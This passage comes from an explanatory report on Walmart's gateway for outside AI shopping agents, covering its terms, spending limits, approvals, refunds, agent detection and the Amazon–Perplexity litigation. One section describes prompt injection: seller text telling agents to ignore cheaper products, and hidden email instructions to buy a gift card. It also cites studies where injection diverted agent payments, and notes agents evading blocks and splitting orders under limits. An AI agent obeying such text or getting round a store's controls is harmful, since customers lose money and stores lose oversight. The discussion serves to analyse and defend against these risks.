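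Walmart doesn't appear to have published a list of admitted agents, and neither OpenAI, Google nor Anthropic is known to have said that its agent uses the gateway. Any of them could be testing it privately, as companies often do in an invitation-only beta.

#### Sparky inside ChatGPT

ChatGPT has had a different connection to Walmart since March 2026. Sparky, Walmart's shopping assistant, runs as an app inside ChatGPT. Customers link their Walmart accounts to the app and pay through Walmart's payment system. The app replaced Instant Checkout, an earlier way to buy inside ChatGPT.

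Sparky and the gateway differ mainly in which company's software does the shopping. A customer who asks the Sparky app for ground coffee under $12 gets suggestions from Walmart's assistant. If ChatGPT used the gateway, it would run the search itself, pick a coffee from the results and ask to place the order.

| | Sparky app in ChatGPT | ChatGPT using the gateway (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests products | Sparky, which Walmart runs | ChatGPT, from the products Walmart returns |
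| Customer's account | Linked to the Sparky app | Linked to an Agent Profile for ChatGPT |
| Completes the purchase | The customer, through Walmart's payment system | ChatGPT, with approval or within a spending limit |
| Comparison with other stores | Unlikely within the app | Possible as part of the same task |

The last row probably matters most to customers. Walmart has no reason to have Sparky mention that another store sells the same coffee for $2 less. ChatGPT could check both stores before buying, although OpenAI may have its own commercial interests.

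Both arrangements use MCP, because OpenAI also builds ChatGPT's apps on it. Evidence that ChatGPT exchanges MCP messages with Walmart therefore wouldn't show that Walmart had admitted it to the gateway. ChatGPT counts as admitted if it has its own Agent Profile and can place orders under it.

#### Gemini and Claude

Walmart built Gemini's connection on the Universal Commerce Protocol, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Walmart and Google Gemini team on AI discovery and shopping experiences push*. This open standard lets agents and businesses connect through a shared system instead of building a separate link for each pair of companies. Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target also helped develop it. The protocol supports MCP, so, as with ChatGPT, MCP messages between Gemini and Walmart wouldn't prove that Gemini uses the gateway.

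Payment also works differently in Gemini, where customers use Google Pay, according to Digiday's *Walmart says ‘open partnerships’ are central to its AI strategy*. Google therefore handles the payment, whereas an agent on the gateway never sees the customer's card, so Google might have little reason to switch to the gateway.

Claude's only link to the gateway is that Claude Duet was previewed on the same day as Walmart's announcement. The Straits Times covered both in one article but reported no agreement between Walmart and Anthropic. Duet would be a natural candidate because it asks for the user's approval before buying, and the technical work should be small because Anthropic created MCP. Until Walmart invites it, Duet would have to use the website like any other unconnected agent.

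### What the agent terms require

Walmart wrote the terms for agents, but software can't take responsibility for breaking them. An agent's maker has to apply for access to the gateway and presumably accepts the terms when it does. Responsibility is less clear when an agent uses the website, because its maker may never have agreed to anything with Walmart. The customer has an account and has accepted Walmart's general terms of use, but may know little about how the agent works.

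Those general terms may also conflict with the new ones. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, says in its summary *Prohibited Conduct and DMCA* that they forbid automated tools that collect data from Walmart's site, which restricts shopping bots. Walmart changed its restrictions on AI and data collection in an update that took effect on 9 September 2026, ConductAtlas reports, six weeks before Walmart announced the agent terms. But in October, Walmart wrote that agents "may shop on Walmart's site through a web browser", which could be permission or just a description of what agents already do. Walmart probably tolerates browser agents that follow the agent terms, but a cautious developer would want written confirmation.

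#### Staying within the shopper's intent

Sunil, quoting The Verge, writes that agents "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends". This rule is stricter than requiring agents to follow instructions. For example, if a customer asks for the cheapest way to get $30 of groceries delivered, an agent might start a Walmart+ trial to avoid the delivery fee. The agent would have followed the instruction, but the customer probably didn't intend to start a membership that renews.

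The reported wording has no exception for honest mistakes. An agent that buys decaf because it overlooked one word has still done something the shopper didn't intend. If Walmart applied the rule literally, every agent would eventually break it, so Walmart presumably has repeated or deliberate violations in mind.

An agent may follow the rule and still do things customers would dislike. If a customer asks for "a good ground coffee" and the agent picks a brand that pays the agent's maker a commission, the customer has still received roughly what they asked for.

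#### Taking only the data the task needs

An agent may access only the information it needs to complete its task. Walmart can enforce much of this rule on the gateway by returning nothing else, but on the website it relies on the agent to comply.

The rule, as reporters describe it, limits what an agent may look at, but not how long its maker may keep the information or what else the maker may do with it. A maker that sells advertising could use a legitimate order for nappies to choose which adverts to show. The reports don't make clear whether Walmart forbids this, though it matters to customers at least as much as the limit on access.

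#### Keeping away from payment details

Under the payment rule, agents can't access card data or change the customer's payment method, even when a change would help the customer. For example, if a customer has a debit card selected and also has a credit card that earns cash back, an agent may not switch to the credit card.

Walmart can enforce both parts of the rule on the gateway by offering no tool that shows or changes a card. The written rule matters more on the website, where the agent shares the customer's login.

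#### Being blocked

Sunil and Rijo write that Walmart will block agents that break the rules, while EconoTimes and Reuters write that it may or could. No one has reported a warning stage, a minimum period or a way to appeal.

The effect also depends on what Walmart blocks. It could cut off an agent's access to one customer's account, which would make sense if that customer's agent had gone wrong. Or it could stop accepting the agent's ID, which would shut out everyone who uses the agent. If 20 of Muse's users received orders they didn't want, blocking Muse entirely would shut out a very large number of customers because of a few faults, and Walmart would lose their orders. Walmart can be much stricter with an agent that has 500 users, because a block would affect far fewer customers.

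Blocking does nothing for a customer who has already received the wrong goods. That customer can use Walmart's ordinary returns process, EconoTimes reports.

### Recognising agents that don't identify themselves

Walmart can recognise an agent on the gateway by its credentials, but those don't help when an agent signs in to the website as the customer. Walmart hasn't explained how it would recognise an agent there, though Amazon's experience suggests some options.

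The simplest way for a website to keep agents out is to ask them to stay away, by listing the automated visitors it doesn't want in a published file called robots.txt. Amazon added two of OpenAI's bots to its file, including the one that fetches live information to answer ChatGPT users' questions. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that such a request isn't legally binding and that bots can ignore it. The request also works only on bots that identify themselves accurately.

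According to EMARKETER, Amazon's policies also bar agents from imitating human behaviour and from evading captchas, the puzzles that sites use to filter out bots. Like Walmart's terms, these rules give the store grounds to act against agents it has detected, but they don't help it detect them.

Stores can detect at least some agents that don't identify themselves. Amazon complained in September that Muse didn't identify itself, but still managed to block it. Muse's users then saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon hasn't explained how it blocked Muse. A store can generally look for visits that come from a data centre instead of a home, clicks faster than a person could make, or thousands of accounts that move through the site in exactly the same way.

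An agent that runs in the customer's own browser is harder to spot, because it shares the customer's device, internet connection and login. Stricter checks would catch more of these agents but would also flag more people by mistake. If Walmart's site had 10 million human visits in a day and its checks wrongly flagged one in 1,000, they would interrupt 10,000 of those visits.

When detection fails, a store can turn to the courts. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyers demanded that the AI company Perplexity stop using its Comet agent in Amazon's store and identify the agents it used. Amazon sued the following month, alleging that Perplexity had concealed its agents. Sunil reports that in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity from accessing Amazon's site through Comet. Suing can work against a known company, but it is slow and of little use against an agent whose maker the store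 can't find.

Agents on the gateway get faster access and are less likely to get stuck, which gives agent makers a reason to identify their agents. But Walmart offers this only to makers it invites. A maker still waiting for an invitation gains little by identifying its agent on the website, and doing so makes the agent easier to block. Invitation-only access therefore encourages some makers to hide their agents, though this incentive should weaken as Walmart admits more of them.

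According to PYMNTS, Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, said the American home-improvement chain will admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they are acting for. Walmart's gateway collects the same two facts once a customer has linked an agent, but Walmart also requires an invitation. As stated, Home Depot's rule would admit a small developer's agent that might still be waiting for an invitation from Walmart.

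Naming the customer helps the store. A builder's agent ordering 200 sheets of plasterboard may need the builder's business account to get the right price, and the store knows whom to contact if the delivery is late. Naming the customer also reduces privacy. A person can look up the price of a drill on a store's website without giving a name, but an agent might not be able to if the rule covers searches as well as purchases.

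In late October, Home Depot was still in talks with Meta about how Muse should identify itself and its user. Meta could have Muse sign its requests with a secret digital key instead of relying on a name, which would let Home Depot check that the requests came from Meta's agent. Proving who the customer is would take another step, such as having the customer sign in to Home Depot.

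## How a customer authorises an agent and approves its purchases

A customer authorises an agent once, by linking it to a Walmart account, and then approves its purchases either one by one or in advance, up to a spending limit. Walmart withholds the customer's password and card number from the agent. These controls do more to limit how much an agent can spend than to ensure that it buys the right thing.

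### Linking an agent to a Walmart account

According to Rijo, set-up begins in the agent's own app, where the agent's first use of the gateway creates its profile. The customer signs in to Walmart to link the profile and then sets what the agent may do. Muse users seem to have had these controls since late November.

In this sequence, the profile exists before Walmart knows whose account it belongs to, so Walmart presumably creates a provisional profile and attaches it to an account when the customer signs in. Until then, an agent might be able to search, but it couldn't order because Walmart would have nobody to charge.

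Each agent gets its own profile, so a customer could give Muse a $100 limit and a newer agent a $50 limit. The two agents could then spend $150 in total without further approval, and each might not have a record of the other's purchases. It is unclear whether a customer can set one limit for all agents combined.

If a couple shares a Walmart account, either of them could presumably link an agent, and its purchases might go on the other's card. Walmart could send a notice to the account's email address whenever someone links an agent, but it hasn't said whether it does.

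### Who sees the password and who holds the card

According to Rijo, only Walmart sees the customer's sign-in. The agent probably receives an access token instead, as is usual with MCP.

The agent terms also keep card details from agents, so an agent placing an order would only have to tell Walmart which cart to buy. Walmart would then charge the card saved in the customer's account.

In September, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). Keeping the card number from the agent's maker addresses one of their main worries, because the maker can't leak a number it doesn't have. But the customer may have given the maker a card for use at other stores, and Walmart can't protect that one.

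Someone who took control of the agent could still order goods. The reported rules stop agents from changing the payment method, but none of them covers delivery addresses. If an agent can add an address, a thief could have a $90 pair of headphones sent there without seeing the customer's card number. Walmart could prevent this by requiring the customer's approval for any new address.

### Approving each order or setting a limit

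Sunil reports that, by default, the customer must approve every purchase. The customer can instead let the agent buy on its own up to a limit they choose. Walmart gives $50, $100 and $200 as examples, and Rijo notes that these aren't fixed tiers.

Walmart says it may ask the customer for another confirmation even when an order is within the limit, according to EconoTimes. Walmart hasn't explained what would trigger this. Sensible triggers might include a new delivery address, 12 packs of something the household usually buys singly, or the third order in an hour.

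It is also unclear whether Walmart asks the customer for approval in its own app or through the agent. This matters most for the default setting, which would be useless if the agent could approve its own orders.

The default works well when the customer is already talking to the agent and can approve the order straight away. It works less well when the agent runs in the background, because a delivery slot or sale price may be gone before the customer responds. A spending limit avoids the wait, but the customer doesn't see the order until the agent has placed it.

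### How a limit would apply to a $63 basket

The basket of coffee, detergent and nappies costs $63. With a $50 limit, the agent shouldn't be able to buy it without approval. Walmart hasn't said whether it would ask the customer or refuse the order. Asking seems more useful, since the customer may approve the extra $13.

With a $100 limit, the agent could buy the basket on its own, unless Walmart asked for a confirmation anyway. If the agent placed the same order twice, perhaps because it lost Walmart's first reply and tried again, the total would be $126. The limit would stop the second order only if it applied to total spending over some period rather than to each order.

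| What the $100 limit covers | First $63 order | Second $63 order, same day | Most the agent could spend in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each order | Allowed | Allowed | No fixed maximum |
| Each day | Allowed, leaving $37 | $26 over the limit | $3,000 |
| Each month | Allowed, leaving $37 | $26 over the limit | $100 |
| All spending until the customer renews the limit | Allowed, leaving $37 | $26 over the limit | $100, unless renewed |

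Rijo found that when Walmart announced the limits, it didn't say whether they apply per order, per day or per month. Walmart doesn't appear to have clarified this publicly as of early December. In November, 虎嗅网 reported that an agent's permission stops once it has used up the limit, which would mean that Walmart keeps a running total. The article gave no source for this, so it may be only the writer's reading of "spending limit". Customers who set up a profile may see the answer on the settings screen.

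A per-order limit would also be easy to get around by splitting an order. With a $50 limit, the agent could split the $63 basket into one order for the coffee and nappies at $43 and another for the detergent at $20. An agent might do this without any bad intent, for example if Walmart refused the full basket and the language model tried another way to finish the task. With a $50 monthly limit, the first order would leave only $7, so Walmart could stop the second.

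Returns and substitutions complicate a running total. If the customer returns the $29 nappies, Walmart has to decide whether to add $29 back to the allowance. A substitution could push an order over the limit without the agent doing anything wrong. The $34 replacement nappies would do this if the limit were $65.

Until Walmart says what period the limit covers, a cautious customer should assume that it applies to each order and that an agent could reach it several times in a day.

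### Order records, revocation and the cardholder comparison

After the duplicate order, the customer could open Muse's profile and see two $63 orders a few minutes apart. If the whole household's orders were in a single list, the customer might think another family member had placed the second one.

The record helps only after the agent has ordered, and only if the customer looks at it. It also probably doesn't show what the customer asked Muse for. To find out whether Muse misread "decaf" or the customer never mentioned it, someone would have to compare Walmart's record with Muse's.

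EconoTimes reports that customers can revoke an agent's access or delete its profile at any time. Revocation should take effect at once if Walmart checks the profile whenever the agent makes a request. An order that a worker is already packing may still arrive, and the customer would have to cancel it in the usual way. Revocation also can't erase what the agent's maker has stored about earlier purchases.

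It is unclear whether deleting a profile also deletes its purchase record. A customer who wants to dispute an order would be safer switching the agent off but keeping the profile until the dispute is over.

Walmart's comparison of an agent to an extra cardholder fits the controls, since a card's account holder can also set a limit, watch the spending and remove the extra user. The comparison is also a slight reason to expect that an agent's limit applies to its total spending, because a card's limit normally applies to the balance and not to each purchase.

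A customer may be worse off when an agent buys the wrong thing than when an extra cardholder does. With an ordinary credit card, the main account holder generally owes whatever an extra cardholder spends, including on things the account holder didn't want. But a parent who gives a teenager a card can at least ask for the money back. An agent has no money, and the customer may have no practical way to recover the loss from the agent's maker.

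### A wrong item below the limit

A spending limit can't detect that an agent bought the wrong product, because it checks the total and not the products. If an agent with a $100 limit buys decaf for $14 when the customer wanted regular coffee, and the basket costs $63, the order still passes.

A lower limit reduces the possible damage but doesn't make the agent more accurate. With a $50 limit, the agent could still buy the wrong coffee every week as part of a smaller order. The limit would also hold up more orders that are correct, so the customer might raise it.

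A customer who approves every order could catch the decaf, if Walmart or the agent shows enough detail. A request that reads "Approve $63?" doesn't describe the coffee. A useful request would list each product with its size, quantity and price, and mark anything that differs from the customer's usual choice. Walmart is well placed to do this because it has the customer's purchase history, even when the agent doesn't.

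### A customer who approves without reading

The default setting relies on the customer to check each order. An agent that orders three times a week would ask for approval 156 times a year. If 150 of those orders are correct, the customer will rarely find a mistake when checking, and may start to approve orders without looking, including the six that are wrong.

In a Gartner survey cited by 虎嗅网, 62% of recent users of AI shopping tools felt that the information the tools gave them wasted their time. The survey covered these tools in general, not agents asking for approval, but a customer who feels this way probably won't study a list of 20 groceries before approving it.

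Asking customers to approve only unusual orders might work better than asking them to approve every order. A customer could let the agent buy routine groceries within a limit. Each request would be more noticeable if Walmart sent 10 a year instead of 156. This depends on Walmart choosing the right orders to ask about, and it might not ask about the decaf order.

Approving a purchase without reading the screen may also hurt the customer later. A customer who has only set a spending limit can argue that they never agreed to a particular product, but that argument is much weaker if they tapped "approve" on a screen that listed it.

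### Product text that misleads the agent

A seller who tells agents to ignore cheaper coffees is using prompt injection, which means planting instructions for a language model in text that the model reads while doing something else. A person would find the instruction odd, but an agent may follow it as if the customer had written it.

Two 2025 studies tested how easily such text and other features of a market sway shopping agents. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had agents based on several leading models choose products. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, reviews and labels to measure how each affected the agents' choices.

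All the models favoured products in the top row of the page but differed in which columns they preferred. They were less likely to pick a product marked as sponsored and more likely to pick one that the shop endorsed. The researchers also had another AI system make small changes to product descriptions to appeal to agents, which could substantially increase a product's share of sales.

That last result is a problem for any store that tries to filter out prompt injections, because a filter can check for commands such as "ignore other products", but a description written to appeal to agents may contain only ordinary, truthful claims. The effect of position also matters, since Walmart decides the order in which products appear. That effect may be larger or smaller on the gateway, where agents receive data instead of a page with rows and columns.

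*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2025, mainly at Microsoft) simulated a larger market in which agents acting for 100 customers dealt with agents acting for 300 businesses, for example to order food. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Results also got worse as the number of options grew.

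The researchers then had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents, with methods ranging from fake credentials to prompt injection. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the attacks, but with OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompt injection diverted all the payments to the dishonest businesses.

Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and current agents may resist these tricks much better. Unlike in the simulated market, agents using the gateway get product data from Walmart and don't bargain with sellers. The studies are therefore better evidence that an agent's behaviour depends on its model than of how often Muse would make mistakes at Walmart. There is no public test of agents shopping through the gateway.

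Walmart's purchase controls would help only a little against a seller who misleads agents into buying slightly more expensive products. If misleading text makes the agent choose a $19 coffee over the $14 one, the basket total rises to $68, still within a $100 limit. A customer who reviews the order sees a real coffee at a believable price. If 10,000 customers each lost $5 this way, they would lose $50,000 in total, but few would notice or complain. Walmart could detect the pattern more easily than any customer, for instance by investigating products that agents buy far more often than people do.

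Misleading text can also come from outside Walmart. An agent that reads its user's email might find a message with hidden instructions to order a $50 gift card and send the code to a stranger. Walmart would receive a correctly formed request from an authorised agent, and a $100 limit would allow the purchase. The default setting would at least show the customer a gift card they hadn't asked for. It is unclear whether Walmart lets agents buy gift cards. There is a good case for excluding gift cards, because a thief can spend the money before the customer notices.

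### What returns cover

Customers can use Walmart's ordinary returns process if an agent doesn't act as they intended, EconoTimes reports. So a customer whose agent buys a $20 detergent they don't want can return it for a refund without proving whose fault it was, just as they could if they had chosen the wrong one themselves.

Returns help less when the customer notices the mistake late. Someone may discover that the coffee is decaf only after opening it, and bread may go stale before they can send it back. If the agent forgot the nappies, there is nothing to return and the customer still has to go out and buy some. Many people will also keep a wrong item that cost $14 because returning it takes time.

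Walmart hasn't promised any extra protection for agents' purchases, such as a longer return period or refunds on opened goods. It also hasn't said whether it bears the full cost of returns or recovers some of it from the agent's maker. Separate profiles would let Walmart see which agents' orders are returned most often. If customers returned 12 of every 100 orders from one agent and 3 of every 100 from another, Walmart could demand that the first agent's maker fix the problem or stop using the gateway.

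### Who pays when a return isn't enough

If an agent buys the wrong thing, some customers will ask their bank to reverse the charge. Banks and payment companies may still treat the purchase as authorised, according to an example from Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that 虎嗅网 relays. Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-checking company Nametag, calls this a new trap for people seeking refunds.

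The US Truth in Lending Act limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use generally counts as unauthorised only if the person who made the purchase had no authority to do so. A customer who links an agent and gives it a $100 limit has granted some authority, but it is unclear whether that authority covers a product the customer never wanted.

Cardholders can also dispute a charge when a store doesn't deliver goods as agreed. That right wouldn't easily cover the decaf, because Walmart delivered what the agent ordered. The mistake happened between the customer and the agent, before Walmart received the order.

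Other cases are clearer. If Walmart let an agent spend $126 against a $100 monthly limit, Walmart's own control would have failed and the customer would have a strong claim against it. The same would apply if Walmart accepted a new order after the customer had deleted the agent's profile. If a thief stole the agent's access token and ordered headphones, the purchase would look much more like ordinary fraud, because neither the customer nor the agent would have chosen it.

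A bank may not be able to tell these cases apart. It might see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), which covers a discussion at a banking conference in November. For the $63 basket, the bank may see only a charge from Walmart. Walmart would have the list of products and the spending limit, and Meta would have the conversation in which the customer asked Muse for coffee.

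Google's Agent Payments Protocol is a set of rules for payments by agents. When a customer disputes a purchase, the records it creates can show what information each participant had, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). The article adds that these records don't help when an agent buys something the customer didn't approve. A record can show that the customer asked for regular coffee and the agent bought decaf, but someone still has to decide who pays. Walmart's gateway isn't known to use Google's protocol.

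*AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Courtney Robinson of the financial-data company Akoya called liability one of many big unsolved questions holding back shopping by agents. Neha Narkhede, a co-founder of the fraud-prevention company Oscilar, expects authorisation to keep holding the business back until the industry settles who may let an AI pay and who is responsible when something goes wrong, according to 虎嗅网. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) also describes the legal protections as murky.

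It may be fairest for the agent's maker to pay for an agent's misreading, since only the maker can improve the agent. But the maker's terms may disclaim responsibility for mistakes, and few customers would sue over a $14 bag of coffee. Walmart could address this in its agreements with makers, for instance by refunding the customer and billing Meta when Muse was clearly at fault. Neither company has published such an arrangement. For now, a customer who can't return a purchase may have to rely on the goodwill of Walmart, the bank or the agent's maker.

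## Why Walmart lets outside agents in

Walmart says it is preparing for a time when shopping through AI agents is common. Agents could also bring it orders that would otherwise go to Amazon, and Walmart has less advertising income to lose than Amazon does. An earlier experiment in ChatGPT seems to have convinced Walmart to open its store to agents while keeping control of the customer's account and the checkout.

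### From the 2025 plan to the Muse partnership

In its May 2025 post, Walmart compared shopping with an agent to a sophisticated web search that could also make purchases. It wanted customers to teach their agents about their budgets, brands and sizes. It also wanted retailers and agent makers to build connections so that a customer's agent could pass the customer's needs to the retailer's own agents. Walmart expected this to work well for essentials that people buy regularly.

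Walmart's first big partnership worked differently. In October 2025 it announced that customers would be able to buy its products without leaving ChatGPT, according to Retail IT Insights' *Walmart Partners With Openai To Create AI-First Shopping Experiences* (2025). The purchases went through Instant Checkout, a feature OpenAI had built, and Walmart had no agent of its own in the conversation.

The Gemini partnership followed in January 2026. Digiday reports that Vasudev, Walmart's US technology chief, compared working with several AI companies to building apps for both iPhones and Android phones. Digiday called this hedging, since nobody knew whether customers would shop through chatbots or which chatbot they would choose. Google had already closed one checkout service, Buy on Google, in 2023.

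Walmart replaced Instant Checkout with Sparky in March and announced its partnership with Muse in September, within days of Amazon blocking Muse. Walmart and Muse had probably been negotiating since before the block, although the timing makes the partnership look like a response to Amazon. When Walmart announced the gateway in October, its chief executive, John Furner, said at a conference in San Francisco that the company was preparing for agents to become mainstream, according to Сизов.

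| Arrangement | What suggests products | How the customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout, announced October 2025 | ChatGPT | OpenAI's checkout in ChatGPT |
| Gemini, announced January 2026 | Gemini, in an experience built by Walmart | Google Pay |
| Sparky in ChatGPT, from March 2026 | Sparky | Walmart's payment system |
| Muse on the gateway, from November 2026 | Muse, from the products Walmart returns | The customer's Walmart account |

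Walmart took back control of both suggestions and payment when it moved from Instant Checkout to Sparky. On the gateway, it gives up some control over suggestions but keeps control of payment. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive responsible for AI and product design, explains in Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision* why the company wanted its own agent inside other assistants. He says a handoff between the two agents keeps Walmart from "being invisible on the customer's journey".

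### Why Walmart dropped Instant Checkout

Danker told Wired in March 2026 that the share of visits ending in a purchase was about a third as high when customers paid inside ChatGPT through Instant Checkout as when they followed links from ChatGPT to Walmart's website. He called the Instant Checkout experience unsatisfying.

Both groups of customers started in ChatGPT, so the comparison is between two ways of paying and not between people who use AI and people who don't. It suggests that Walmart's own checkout sold more, but there are several other possible explanations for the gap:

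- The products differed. Walmart sold only some of its range through Instant Checkout, and those products may have been harder to sell.
- The customers may have differed too. Someone who clicks through to a shop has already shown interest, while someone who sees a "buy" button in a chat may only have asked a question. How much this matters depends on what Walmart counted as a visit.
- Instant Checkout initially sold one item at a time. That may be fine for a lamp, but it is a poor way to buy 20 groceries.

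Walmart doesn't appear to have published the two rates or the number of visits behind them. There is also no public sign that it ran a better test, which would have offered the same product to similar customers and randomly shown them either Instant Checkout or a link.

The figures were still a reasonable basis for dropping Instant Checkout, even without knowing exactly why it sold less than the alternative. OpenAI was also moving away from the feature that month and letting merchants use their own checkouts, so Walmart may not have been able to keep it for long.

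The figures are much weaker evidence that people don't want to buy through an assistant. Walmart probably didn't draw that conclusion, since it built a gateway that lets agents complete purchases. The gateway has some features that Instant Checkout lacked, such as a cart for several items and a link to the customer's Walmart account.

### Why AI shoppers can still be more likely to buy

On 8 December, PYMNTS's *Walmart Sees Higher Conversion Rates From AI Shoppers* (2026) reported that people who reach Walmart through AI shopping agents are more inclined to buy. This finding presumably compares them with Walmart's other visitors, while in March Walmart compared two groups of ChatGPT users. That difference could explain why the December finding and the March figures seem to contradict each other.

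Both can be true. As a made-up example, suppose every 1,000 visits of each kind lead to 10 purchases through Instant Checkout, 30 through links from ChatGPT, and 20 by ordinary visitors to the website. Instant Checkout would then convert at a third of the rate of the links, as Danker said, and people who follow the links would be 50% more likely to buy than ordinary visitors.

PYMNTS adds that many of these shoppers have decided what to buy by the time they reach Walmart. A person who asks ChatGPT to compare five vacuum cleaners and then clicks on one has already done most of the browsing. Another person might visit Walmart's site four times to compare the same five and make at most one purchase. The first person has a higher conversion rate even if both buy the same vacuum cleaner.

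A high conversion rate therefore doesn't show that AI brings Walmart extra sales. Amazon's figures for its assistant, Rufus, have the same weakness. According to Digiday, Amazon says shoppers who use Rufus are 60% more likely to finish a purchase, but people who ask an assistant about a product may already be keener to buy.

Conversion rates will also be harder to interpret on the gateway. An agent might search Walmart 15 times for one order, or check Walmart's prices every morning for a month without buying anything. Walmart would learn more by measuring whether customers spend more in total after they link an agent.

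### Amazon's case for keeping agents out

Amazon mainly argues that a store should be able to decide which businesses sell on its behalf. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on 20 September.

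According to Constantin, Amazon also complained that Meta never told it Muse would use the store and that Muse doesn't identify itself. Amazon accused Muse of collecting account data and said the agent appears to capture and store customers' login details. No court has ruled on these allegations. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords or payment methods because it uses them from secure storage.

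Customers could be worse off in other ways. Amazon says agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products that don't reflect their past purchases. Modern Retail (2025) reports that Amazon has also complained that many agents give wrong prices, delivery times and stock levels. If an agent promises delivery on Tuesday and the parcel arrives on Friday, the customer may well blame Amazon.

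The argument is strongest where an agent's mistake would be costly. A store must handle stolen accounts, unwanted orders and returns, even when it had no say in how the agent works. Amazon argued in a court filing, summarised by MLex (2026), that website owners are best placed to guard against agents that go wrong. An owner can watch all the traffic on its site, while a customer sees only their own orders.

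But most of these complaints are reasons to control agents, not to exclude them all. Walmart's gateway identifies each agent, keeps the customer's password from it and gives it current prices. Amazon could build something similar and still refuse companies it didn't trust. Its complaint about personalisation is also weaker if the customer chose the agent to avoid Amazon's suggestions.

Amazon hasn't always given other shops the choice it wants for itself. Its Buy For Me tool buys products from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon, noticed orders from unfamiliar Amazon email addresses around Christmas 2025 and discovered that Amazon had copied her product listings. She didn't mind the sales at first,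 but then customers began to complain. Her case suggests that Amazon cares less about shops having that choice when its own agent does the buying, though this doesn't make its objections to Muse wrong.

### What the courts have decided about Perplexity

PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes the main allegations in Amazon's November 2025 suit over Perplexity's Comet agent. Amazon says that it put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025, and that Perplexity released a version that got around it within 24 hours. Amazon says it then told Perplexity's chief executive twice in September that Comet had no permission to use the store.

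Perplexity says customers' login details stay on their own devices, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity also argues that Amazon is trying to suppress a competitor that threatens Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon, finding "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's customer accounts while the case continued, but delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could ask the appeals court for a longer pause. The appeals court granted one, so the order seems never to have taken effect.

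On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals cancelled it. The opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (published by FindLaw), depends on how the Comet browser works. Comet runs on the customer's computer, requests pages from Amazon, and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on what to do next. Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, the court found that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, using the agent as a tool.

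The judges also thought Amazon had weak evidence of harm. Amazon argued that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges doubted that customers would blame Amazon much for an agent they had chosen to use. Perplexity pointed out that Amazon's own security expert couldn't fully reproduce the reported risks.

On 10 September, the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In the latest known step in the case, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint on 21 September, which also alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The case hasn't reached a final judgment.

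The August ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit agents, and the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A court might also rule differently on an agent that contacts Amazon from its maker's servers, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Tool or Intruder* (2026). If Muse works that way, Meta can't safely rely on Perplexity's win.

Amazon could still win on other grounds, such as breach of contract. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the hacking law in 2022, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on its conduct.

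### What each retailer stands to gain or lose

Walmart mainly stands to win customers from Amazon. Scot Wingo, founder of ReFiBuy, told Digiday that Walmart sees AI as a chance "to outflank Amazon for the first time". Wingo has a commercial interest in this idea because ReFiBuy helps retailers sell through AI agents. EMARKETER also expects early movers such as Walmart to have a large advantage, even if customers adopt agents slowly.

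Amazon has more to lose than Walmart from letting outside agents in. It earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to a post by Ivinco that cites Amazon's annual report. Much of this income depends on people looking at its pages. A seller might pay for its coffee to appear at the top of the search results, but that placement gives an agent looking for the cheapest coffee little reason to choose it. In the mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built, agents were less likely to pick sponsored products.

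The analyst Eric Seufert argues that retailers block agents to keep control of the customer relationship and how people discover products, according to PPC Land's *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle*. Walmart has the same incentive, but its advertising business is much smaller than Amazon's. It may also hope to recover some of the lost advertising income, since it proposed advertising aimed at agents in a 2025 post. There is no evidence that it sells places in the gateway's results.

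#### When an agent's order is worth having

A retailer earns less from an order placed through an agent if the order brings in no advertising income or the agent's maker takes a commission. Whether the retailer gains overall depends on how many of those orders it would have received anyway.

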